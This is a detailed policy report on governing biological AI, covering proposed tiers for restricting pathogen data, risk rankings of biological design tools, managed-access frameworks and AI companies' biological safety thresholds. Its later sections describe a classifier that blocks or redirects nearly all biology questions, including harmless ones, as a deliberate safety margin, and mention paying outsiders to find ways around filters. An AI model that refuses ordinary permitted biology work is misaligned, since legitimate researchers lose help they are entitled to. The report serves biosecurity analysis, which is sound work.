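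Learned and colleagues describe one outright refusal. They applied in November 2017 for data behind a published paper, and the repository turned them down in January 2018 because it was going to put everything on a new cloud platform. The platform opened that April, but the data were still not on it by March 2019.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite this study when they write that scientists have found some NIH access decisions arbitrary, obscure or aimed at disfavoured research. They add that appeals are difficult or impossible. The study is good evidence of delay but weak evidence of arbitrary decisions, because the one refusal it reports came with a reason, though a frustrating one. It also covers only one team and is seven years old. The much shorter wait at All of Us suggests that vetting users once can avoid some of the delay, although All of Us controls only its own data and has fewer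 parties to satisfy.

Secure computing can add costs. One repository required Treehouse to analyse just under 900 samples on the repository's own cloud, which was initially estimated to cost more than $50,000. The team negotiated a lower price, but a small laboratory might have given up.

### Five levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues published the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Science* in February 2026 and described them in more detail in a separate paper. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the idea to the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. The name echoes biosafety levels (BSLs), but the two scales do not correspond. For example, BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

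| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | No restrictions; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of who downloads what |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and evasion of diagnostic tests, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity accreditation |
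| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, inside a TRE |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, inside a TRE with further checks |

BDL-1 is broad enough to include a newly sequenced tomato virus, because plants count as complex organisms. BDL-2 and higher levels mainly cover data that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, which laboratories usually have to measure.

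Some of the controls resemble those already used to protect privacy. Identity accreditation is like the All of Us passport because it depends on who the user is. Use approval is closer to review by a data access committee (DAC). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* does not define "pre-screening", so it is unclear what additional steps a BDL-4 applicant would face compared with a BDL-3 applicant.

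Other controls come from cybersecurity, and several are not ready. At BDL-2, data would carry hidden marks so officials could trace leaks, but Bloomfield and colleagues say these marks are hard to preserve once someone edits the data. BDL-3 calls for recognising users by how they type and move the cursor, which takes months of observation for each person. It also calls for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from everyone, including the system's administrators. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that keeping data hidden throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. A government that adopted the scheme soon would have to start with the simpler measures.

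The scheme applies only to new data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health systems that rely on it. She adds that laboratories have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need, so controls on new data could still make a difference.

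That argument is stronger for the upper levels. Public databases already hold many viral genomes, the kind of data used to fine-tune Evo 2, so restricting the next genome at BDL-1 would add little protection. Large sets of laboratory measurements are scarcer and more expensive to produce, so an attacker would find them harder to replace.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their tiers hypotheses that need testing. They want clearer rules than past oversight had, and criticise US policies on dual-use research for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet they use the same phrase to define each of their own levels from BDL-1 upwards, which begins with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They propose a Pathogen Data Board that would turn these definitions into objective rules naming virus families, data types and quantities. Until someone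 writes those rules, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

Their other main lessons from past oversight are about fairness to researchers. The government would guarantee deadlines for decisions on classification and access, and a researcher could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants.

### How well the privacy comparison works

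Privacy rules protect identifiable people, who can agree to let researchers publish their genomes and, in many countries, can complain to a regulator about misuse. With pathogen data, the risk falls on the public. Neither the virologist who made the measurements nor the patient who gave the sample can accept a pandemic risk for everyone else, so the consent exception in NIH's draft has no equivalent here.

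A virologist who is refused data will protest, and under the BDL proposal she could appeal. If a committee wrongly approves someone, there is no complainant, so the mistake will probably go unnoticed unless harm follows, and perhaps even then. Appeals would therefore correct decisions that were too strict but not those that were too lenient. Regular audits, such as those All of Us carries out, would help find the lenient ones.

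US rules on human data already restrict researchers partly to protect the public, so the contrast between privacy and pathogen data is less sharp than it used to be. NIH's draft policy cites national security as well as participants' interests, and the exclusion of countries of concern applies regardless of participants' wishes.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Privacy specialists can estimate how easily someone could identify the people in a dataset, and All of Us has a method for doing so. To find out what a pathogen dataset contributes to a model, researchers would have to train models with and without it and compare the results, which is slow and expensive. In 2025, the National Academies doubted that anyone could identify in advance the data behind a dangerous prediction while keeping the data behind related useful ones. They expected developers to have to exclude large amounts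 of data, which would hinder research. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It found such filtering effective and selective, though not necessarily durable, but a committee still couldn't use that finding to decide which tier a particular dataset belongs in.

Pathogen data are also harder than hospital records to make safe by removing the sensitive part. A hospital record is still useful for most research without the patient's name, but in dual-use measurements, such as those of how a virus escapes immunity, the useful part is also the hazardous part. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that secure systems could hold numerical summaries instead of raw sequences where feasible, but a model may be able to learn from the summaries too. In this respect pathogen data are more like human genomes than hospital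 records, and the main protection for both pathogen data and genomes is control over who uses the data and where.

The privacy precedent is most useful for controls such as isolated computers, identity checks and download records, which work the same way whatever makes the data sensitive. Existing trusted research environments show that many researchers can work productively under these controls, although mostly on ordinary statistical analysis. Training a large model needs far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with usage fees helping to cover its running costs.

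Checking outputs would be much harder than enforcing a minimum count of participants. The checker would need to recognise a dangerous sequence or protocol, and might also have to decide whether to let a trained model leave the system. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data inside the system, much as All of Us does. Vaccine companies could then use such a model only on someone else's computers, which some would find hard to accept.

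### The objection from open science, and the problem of outbreaks

Open data made many of today's biological tools possible, including protein-structure models, which were trained on a public database that laboratories had filled over decades. Sharing also lets other scientists find mistakes, which was part of NIH's reason for requiring it. The burden of restrictions tends to fall on those with the least money, as Learned and colleagues found with cancer data.

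The main reply is that the restrictions would be narrow and that qualified scientists could still use the data. Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's lead authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where people can download them anonymously. She added that developers who leave viral data out of training have no expert guidance on which data are risky. Axios also reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say these researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls, which does not amount to support for these five levels.

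Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that data controls could make open models safer to release. If nobody can easily get the data needed to restore a dangerous ability, a developer has less reason to withhold the weights. This trade-off is attractive for open science, but it works only for abilities that require data not yet public. They claim the scheme is better than hasty restrictions after an incident, which is plausible but difficult to test.

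The reply is less convincing on cost. dbGaP is also based on the principle that "legitimate researchers should have access", yet Treehouse waited months for access. Whether the BDL scheme would do better depends on its deadlines, staff and subsidised computing, all of which governments would have to fund for as long as it ran.

The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data in real time can save many lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that this exemption would have been hardest to use when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, before anyone knew that it would cause a pandemic. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus bound to human cells, work that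 might well have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were using the early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions while the severity of the outbreak was still unclear.

An exemption is also permanent in practice, because nobody can recall the data after the outbreak ends. Over time, the open data would include detailed measurements of viruses already known to spread among people.

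Vetting people in advance might ease both problems. Researchers with a credential like the All of Us passport could start work on restricted outbreak data within hours, without waiting for a panel to declare an emergency or for anyone to publish the data. The scheme would have to enrol enough laboratories before an outbreak, including in poorer countries, where outbreaks may well begin but few institutions may have the staff to meet the scheme's conditions.

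## How are biological AI tools ranked by risk?

Controls on new pathogen data would do little about the biological AI tools that already exist. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a policy research institute, found 1,131 such tools from 76 countries for their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. Most probably pose little danger, and there aren't enough specialists to examine every one closely, so several groups have proposed ways to pick out the few that need attention.

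The groups had different purposes. Pannu and colleagues wanted to tell model testers what to look for. The index's researchers wanted to identify which existing tools need closer assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wrote for developers deciding who may use a tool. The same tool can therefore rank high in one scheme and low in another without either being wrong.

### Starting from dangerous experiments

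Pannu and colleagues based their list of capabilities on the May 2024 US policy for dual-use research. For each category of research in the policy, they described an AI capability that would have a similar effect. Most of what biologists know about how viruses spread and cause disease came from slow trial and error in the laboratory. A model that reliably predicted these things would let people skip much of that work, whatever their purpose.

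Much of the list was a forecast. In 2025 only one of its examples, generating versions of a virus that escape immunity, had been "fully realized and scientifically validated". Researchers had also explored designing more toxic molecules on computers, and several other capabilities were in development. The July 2026 policy that replaced the 2024 one covers many of the same outcomes, so the list still has a basis in current policy.

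Pannu and colleagues would test first for capabilities that could help someone create a contagious agent able to cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable event among animals or plants. They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to common, less serious accidents. They put the worst outcomes first partly because testing models for every way they might contribute to an accident or a crime would take enormous effort. The drawback is that a tool for designing toxins might wait a long time for testing, even if it worked very well.

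Turning the list into tests is difficult. Testers can ask a chatbot written questions, but a model that works with DNA sequences needs a computational task. Evo 2's developers adapted ProteinGym, a public benchmark for predicting how mutations affect proteins. A good score doesn't prove that a designed sequence would work. Someone would have to make the sequence to find out, and making a dangerous one could cause an accident. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would ideally measure the worrying ability using something safe.

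Pannu and colleagues also want developers to set thresholds before testing and to say in advance what they will do if a model crosses one. Otherwise, a developer who has spent a year on a model could decide after a bad result that the threshold should have been higher.

### The Global Risk Index

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. The researchers sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment automation. They then shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of those for detailed assessment.

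Each of the 57 tools received two scores, which were then combined. The first measures misuse-relevant capability, or how much the tool could help someone do harm. The second measures maturity and availability, or how well developed the tool is and how easily people can get it.

To judge capability, the researchers described what misuse would look like in each category. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI, adapts these scenarios for developers. For tools that predict pathogens' properties, the concerns include identifying traits that could make a disease more severe or let it infect new hosts. For tools that automate experiments, they include producing a harmful agent more efficiently.

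RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of 57 tools Red, indicating high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine designers also need to predict these mutations, so a Red rating is better read as a reason to examine a tool closely than as a finding that nobody should use it.

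Of the 57 tools, 23% were Red, a figure people often quote. The researchers chose the tools partly to cover different tasks, designs and kinds of possible misuse, so this percentage is not an estimate of how many biological AI tools are dangerous. The share among all 1,131 is probably much lower. Because the sample is so small, moving three tools from Red to Amber would cut the figure to about 18%.

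According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the most concerning tools (8 of 13) were fully open source. The scoring method partly explains this, because tools that are easier to get score higher. But Chan and colleagues report that the researchers also compared capability with accessibility directly and found no correlation. Developers of the more dangerous tools were apparently no more cautious about releasing them than other developers. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

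The rating came too late to restrict the existing versions of those eight open tools. It could still influence whether a funder supports a more powerful successor, or which designs DNA suppliers prepare to screen for.

The index also goes out of date quickly, as most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. Automated web searches would eventually look for new tools, a specialised language model would screen them first using their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that looked important. Developers would also get a calculator that estimates a model's risk and suggests voluntary safeguards, based on the model's characteristics and their plans for releasing it. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, which is wise, since a developer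 could keep adjusting the answers until the estimate looked acceptable.

### Rating the user separately

How dangerous a tool is depends partly on who has it. *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), by Adeline Williams and colleagues at RAND, therefore rates two things separately. One is the actor's capacity, as *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The other is the biological change the actor wants to make, with risk factors such as a wider host range, immune evasion and better transmission.

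Rating a tool's ease of use separately from the worst thing it can design is useful because either can change without the other. If a language-model agent learns to run a difficult design program, less skilled people can use the program, but the worst thing it can design stays the same. A single score would go up without showing why, while separate scores would make clear that the agent is the new problem and that restricting it might help more than restricting the program.

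Chan and colleagues give further reasons to consider each type of actor separately. People working alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and still have to do the laboratory work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment. An insider at a legitimate institution may already have passed the checks that would stop a stranger. A state programme may add little to its existing capabilities, though a small gain could matter more than it would for other actors.

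The RAND method is narrower than the index, since it covers only selected changes to viruses. It also depends on assumptions about attackers, and there are few known cases to check those assumptions against.

### NTI's four levels

NTI's framework is the most practical of the schemes for a developer about to release a tool. Carter and Butchello based it on case studies of six organisations that had managed or considered managing access, interviews with 15 other people, and a workshop. Many of these organisations had judged their own biosecurity risk case by case, with little guidance. The framework has four risk levels, and the conditions for access depend on whether the developer hands over the whole model or offers it as a hosted service.

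| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights) | Hosted access, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | All users | All users |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3: medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

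Above level 1, hosting a tool moves the conditions down one level, because the host keeps control of the model. A developer who hosts a medium-risk tool can apply the same checks as one who gives out the full version of a low-risk tool. The rule also gives developers an incentive to host, because they can serve more people with less vetting. Hosting may also widen access, since many scientists lack the computers or programming skill to run a downloaded model.

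The checks build on one another:

| Type of user | What the developer checks |
|---|---|
| All users | Nothing |
| Identifiable, legitimate users | A working email address or phone number, and affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools |
| Users with a reason to use the tool | Also firmer proof of identity, such as a video call or official identification; signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications; and safety training, if available |
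| Users with a specific project | Also the project plans, using evidence such as grant documents, the institution's support or a conversation with a colleague |

These checks are fairly light. For a high-risk order, DNA suppliers often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than NTI suggests even at level 4. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a biological AI tool produces information, not physical material, but they add that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

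The levels also affect what users may do with a copy of a tool. At level 1 an ordinary open-source licence may be enough. At level 2 the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid sharing. A licence depends on people obeying it, so for the riskier tools Carter and Butchello suggest developers could provide the weights inside a protected computing system that prevents downloads.

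Assigning the level is the hardest step. The developer first considers how far the tool could contribute to the misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index. Then the developer looks for three factors that may justify a higher level:

- the developer trained or tested the model on new experimental data, especially data about pathogens;
- the model can produce working designs very different from anything in nature;
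- the model works across a wide range of organisms.

Carter and Butchello give an example for each level rather than a formula for combining these factors. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave, is at level 4. The examples for levels 2 and 3 are harder to assign to a level.

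### Two models under different rules

The medium-risk example is a model trained on adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Many people already have antibodies to this virus that can stop a treatment from working. The model designs variants that escape that immunity, and it is unlikely to work for other viruses. The low-risk example is a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt for many tasks. It was trained on a huge variety of protein or genome sequences and generalises across many forms of life, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory.

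The narrow medical vector model ranks above the broad genome model, even though breadth can raise a tool's level. This is probably because the vector model is built for a function that would be worrying in a dangerous virus, while the genome model has only shown general promise on a computer.

The table below applies several schemes' rules to these two models, treating the broad one as a genome model. The ratings are illustrative, not official, and except for the NTI levels, the schemes' developers might rate the models differently.

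| Rule | Gene-therapy vector model | Broad genome model | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI risk level | Medium | Low | Vector model |
| Pandemic-scale harm first (Pannu and colleagues) | Has a listed capability, but for a virus unlikely to cause a pandemic | Might apply to many pathogens, so worth testing early | Probably the genome model |
| Capability and availability (Global Risk Index) | More specific capability; lower score if the company keeps it private | Less certain capability; higher score if anyone can download it | Depends on how each is released |
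| Severity and actor (RAND's scoring tool) | Needs an assumed user | Needs an assumed user and a chosen task | Unclear |
| Computing power used in training | Probably small | Could be very large | Genome model |

A rule based on computing power could thus reverse NTI's ranking. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10²³ computing operations. A large genome model could exceed that threshold, while a model of one small virus almost certainly would not. Halstead considers it an open question how well computing power predicts the risk of biological AI tools.

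Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, supports the same conclusion with two real models. AlphaFold 3 used about 1.38 × 10²³ operations, just over the old limit. RFdiffusion, which designs entirely new proteins, used about 2.14 × 10²⁰, roughly 645 times fewer. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting structures, yet only AlphaFold 3 was over the limit. Small models can also perform very well. GEMME, which uses only a handful of simple parameters, ranked tenth of 72 models on one ProteinGym test.

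Suppose the company that made the vector model has kept it private, and it scores low on the Global Risk Index partly for that reason. The company can't use the low score to justify releasing the model, because release would raise the score. NTI avoids this problem by setting the risk level first and then using it to decide on access. Including availability makes sense for the index because its purpose is to find tools that people could misuse now.

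Laboratory validation could change the order again. Suppose a team uses the broad model to design several proteins unlike any in nature, makes them, and finds that they work. The model may now deserve a higher level under NTI's criteria, although its weights have not changed. If it moved from level 2 to level 3, people who wanted the full model would have to give stronger proof of identity and a reason for using it. Hosted access, previously open to everyone, would require an affiliation.

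Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and obtained 16 that worked. The experiment shows that the models can produce working genomes, which nobody could have known from computer scores alone, though it doesn't show that they could design a virus that infects people.

The laboratory work may come after release, and a different team may do it. If the developer had already given the full model to everyone with a university email address, raising its level would mostly affect new users and future versions. Developers of broad models would therefore do well to consider, before release, what level the model would deserve if its designs worked, and choose the form of access accordingly. If a model could plausibly reach level 3, hosting it first and publishing the weights later would let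 the developer still restrict access if its level rose.

Because NTI's approach includes validation as a factor, a developer who tests a tool's designs may face stricter conditions than one who publishes an equally capable tool untested. Yet testing is good science, and it shows users whether the tool is worth having. A reviewer should treat missing laboratory results as uncertainty about the tool, not as evidence that it is safe.

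### Objections to the rankings

Some specialists doubt that anyone is ready to rank these tools. Rivera, writing for EBRC, an engineering biology consortium, argues that there is no agreed threat model, meaning a shared account of who might misuse a biological AI tool, which tool they would use and how. Threat models for chatbots are better developed. Without an agreed model for biological AI tools, Rivera says, it is unclear which of them should have managed access, who should manage it and who should be given access.

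Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for current tools. Most academic groups can't afford to run a hosted service, and users often can't adapt a hosted model to their own problem. Restricted tools are also harder to check. After *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, scientists complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been denied access to the code. Rivera still expects that more powerful tools may soon justify stronger controls, and wants the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to build the computing systems to host them.

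The misuse scenarios in the Global Risk Index and the NTI paper only partly answer the objection. "Engineering a more harmful toxin", for example, describes an outcome but not who would attempt it or what currently stops them. Carter and Butchello concede that a good assessment requires knowing how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and what different attackers can do, and that many developers lack access to this expertise. RAND's separate rating of the actor helps fill this gap.

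The gap matters more for tools in the middle of the scale, where a different view of the likely attacker could easily move a tool up or down a level. Almost any plausible threat model would include a tool trained on high-risk pathogens and validated in the laboratory, so developers can reasonably restrict such a tool now.

Although their conclusions differ, NTI and Rivera both want someone other than the academic developer to pay for hosting. But NTI's interviewees said that if the national laboratories hosted the tools, some foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said that some researchers may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their subject could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

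Nobody has validated the cut-offs between levels either. Carter and Butchello say that best practices for assigning levels "are not established". Researchers can't check whether the highest-rated tools lead to the most harm, because there are no known cases to learn from, so the ratings depend on expert judgement. When Chan and colleagues published their review in September 2026, no published study had shown an AI model designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

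Test scores can't yet replace that judgement. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some sequence tests by using simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without any useful understanding of biology. Its training data may also have included similar questions. A more modest check would be for several teams to rate the same tools independently and publish how often they agree. Frequent disagreement would show that the rules were too vague to support restrictions, though agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings were right.

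Such a check is difficult while the ratings are secret. RAND's public description gives the number of Red tools but not their names, and the new observatory will share its detailed assessments only with trusted governments. There is good reason for this, since a public list of the most dangerous tools, many of them free to download, would help people who want to cause harm choose one. But a university may not know that it hosts a Red tool, and developers can't dispute ratings they have never seen. RAND could reduce the problem by confidentially telling each developer their tool's rating and inviting a reply. Its planned calculator would help developers think about risk, but they still wouldn't know what the experts concluded.

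Most of these ratings apply to one tool at a time, so they miss the combined abilities that worry both Zakaria and the Frontier Model Forum. How far agents can already get with these tools is uncertain. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can manage the first steps. They did not establish that agents can complete a dangerous design, and they recommend testing for that specifically.

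Basic checks on users can keep many automated visitors out of hosted services. A tool that anyone can download has no such protection, and its risk rating may become too low when a better AI agent appears, even if the tool never changes.

Evaluators cannot rate every combination, because the index's 57 tools alone make 1,596 pairs, before counting agents or automated laboratories. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to test an agent together with the tools it can use, instead of the underlying model alone. Evaluators could sensibly start with the 13 Red tools and the few leading general-purpose models that most agents run on. They could repeat those tests whenever a major new model comes out, and change a tool's rating if the combination has become more capable.

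## Which capabilities do AI companies restrict, and how do they decide?

A Red rating from RAND does not by itself change who may download a tool, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can immediately restrict their own hosted models if they decide those models are too dangerous for general use, because they can decline any request. Each company has a written safety framework that describes which biological abilities concern it and what it will do when a model has them. The company sets the threshold, arranges the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

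### What the thresholds say

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two chemical and biological thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had two, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a non-novel weapon | The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
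| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | None | Internal governance councils |

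For its higher threshold, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks only a specialist who could make its weapon project succeed, and the world has only a few hundred such people. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of recruiting the specialist, and if the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline makes it harder for a company to argue that each new model adds little to the last one.

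When a model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, the company applies protections it calls ASL-3. Automated filters block dangerous requests, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters and guards the model's weights against theft. If a model crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would apply protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to harm.

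Anthropic recommends much more than this for the industry as a whole. At the higher threshold, it thinks safeguards should be strong enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat them reliably. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone, because if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Its previous policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. Anthropic would therefore no longer be obliged to hold back a model that crossed the higher threshold, though it could still choose to.

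OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a "High" model, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests designed to flag a model before it reaches a capability threshold, and the company's councils then review the case for release.

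Company insiders make the final decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the risk. This exception is sensible because that argument is the easiest one for a company under commercial pressure to make.

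### From test results to a judgement

Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5, a model on general sale, as having CB-1 capabilities. It put Claude Opus 5.5 at the same level in that model's system card (September 2026), the testing report that accompanies the model.

The Mythos models, which Anthropic considers its most capable for biology, have been harder to classify. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 was more capable, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2, with some uncertainty. In November 2026, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026),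 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the evidence for Mythos 5.1 came from automated tests, experts who tried to get dangerous help out of the model, and a tabletop exercise. The exercise paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the risk determination depended mostly on the tests that people ran, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

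Exercises with human experts probably come closer to the real concern than a written quiz would, but they are slow and hard to repeat, and a weak result might reflect the participants' lack of skill with the model. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, explains why no company can run the decisive experiment: "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Cybersecurity is easier to test, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in.

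Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to set thresholds before testing. Anthropic has described its thresholds in advance, but it says it can't yet specify which results would mean that a model had crossed one, so much of the decision is still made after the results are in. Anthropic also revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind. The revision may well have been an improvement, but it makes judgements from before and after that date harder to compare.

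### One model, sold in two forms

The thresholds have little bearing on what a biologist can do with Claude. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are both at CB-1, yet Anthropic sells Opus 5 to the public and vets everyone who wants Mythos. It sells the model underlying Mythos to unvetted customers as Fable, with stricter safeguards.

When someone asks Fable a question, a smaller AI system called a classifier checks whether it concerns restricted biology. If so, an Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

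In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier, which cut these redirections by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, and give doctors more support. It still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. As a deliberate safety margin, the classifier also continued to block some requests that were very likely harmless. Fable 5.2, released in November, works similarly, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says flagged biology questions go to Opus 5.

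Anthropic uses such broad categories because dangerous and useful work can look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A skilled attacker could describe a harmful project as ordinary drug research, and a classifier that sees only the request would have difficulty telling them apart. But this means Anthropic restricts much of professional biology, far more than either threshold describes. A chemist designing an enzyme for washing powder could easily have her request redirected.

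Restricting access by model also has a weakness, because a model on general sale can quickly catch up with one reserved for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models design proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. Mythos 5.1, which was reserved for vetted users, scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. One test of protein design is only weak evidence about weapons, but if Opus keeps catching up, Anthropic will have to keep strengthening its safeguards or accept that the public has access to capabilities it recently considered too risky.

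Vetted scientists can avoid the redirection through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and enrolled the first participants when it released Mythos 5.1. It now invites life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which may worry drug companies with trade secrets. It is building a system that would run the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

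According to the Irish Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that pharmaceutical companies already have protocols for handling dangerous material and that "we can piggyback on those protocols". GovAI's proposed biosafety certificate depends on the same idea. Relying on existing protocols is a reasonable way to judge Novartis or Moderna, but it helps much less with a new company that has no protocols to inspect.

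### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI has more levels of access. Anyone can ask its mainline models about biology, subject to the standard safeguards. These safeguards can create a lot of friction for some researchers with beneficial aims, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Organisations that need more can apply for trusted access to the mainline models, or for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences.

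| Level | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainline models | Help with biology under standard safeguards | The public |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models for approved biology work | Vetted organisations |
| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday science, with stricter monitoring than the Research tier | Approved organisations |
| Rosalind Research | A Research version of Rosalind 5.5 for frontier biology and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind | Organisations that pass a further review |

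To get the second level, an organisation must prove its identity and show that its research fits its institutional mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also asks it to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. A large drug company probably has most of these measures in place, but a three-person start-up would have to set them up and might reasonably hesitate to accept the liability.

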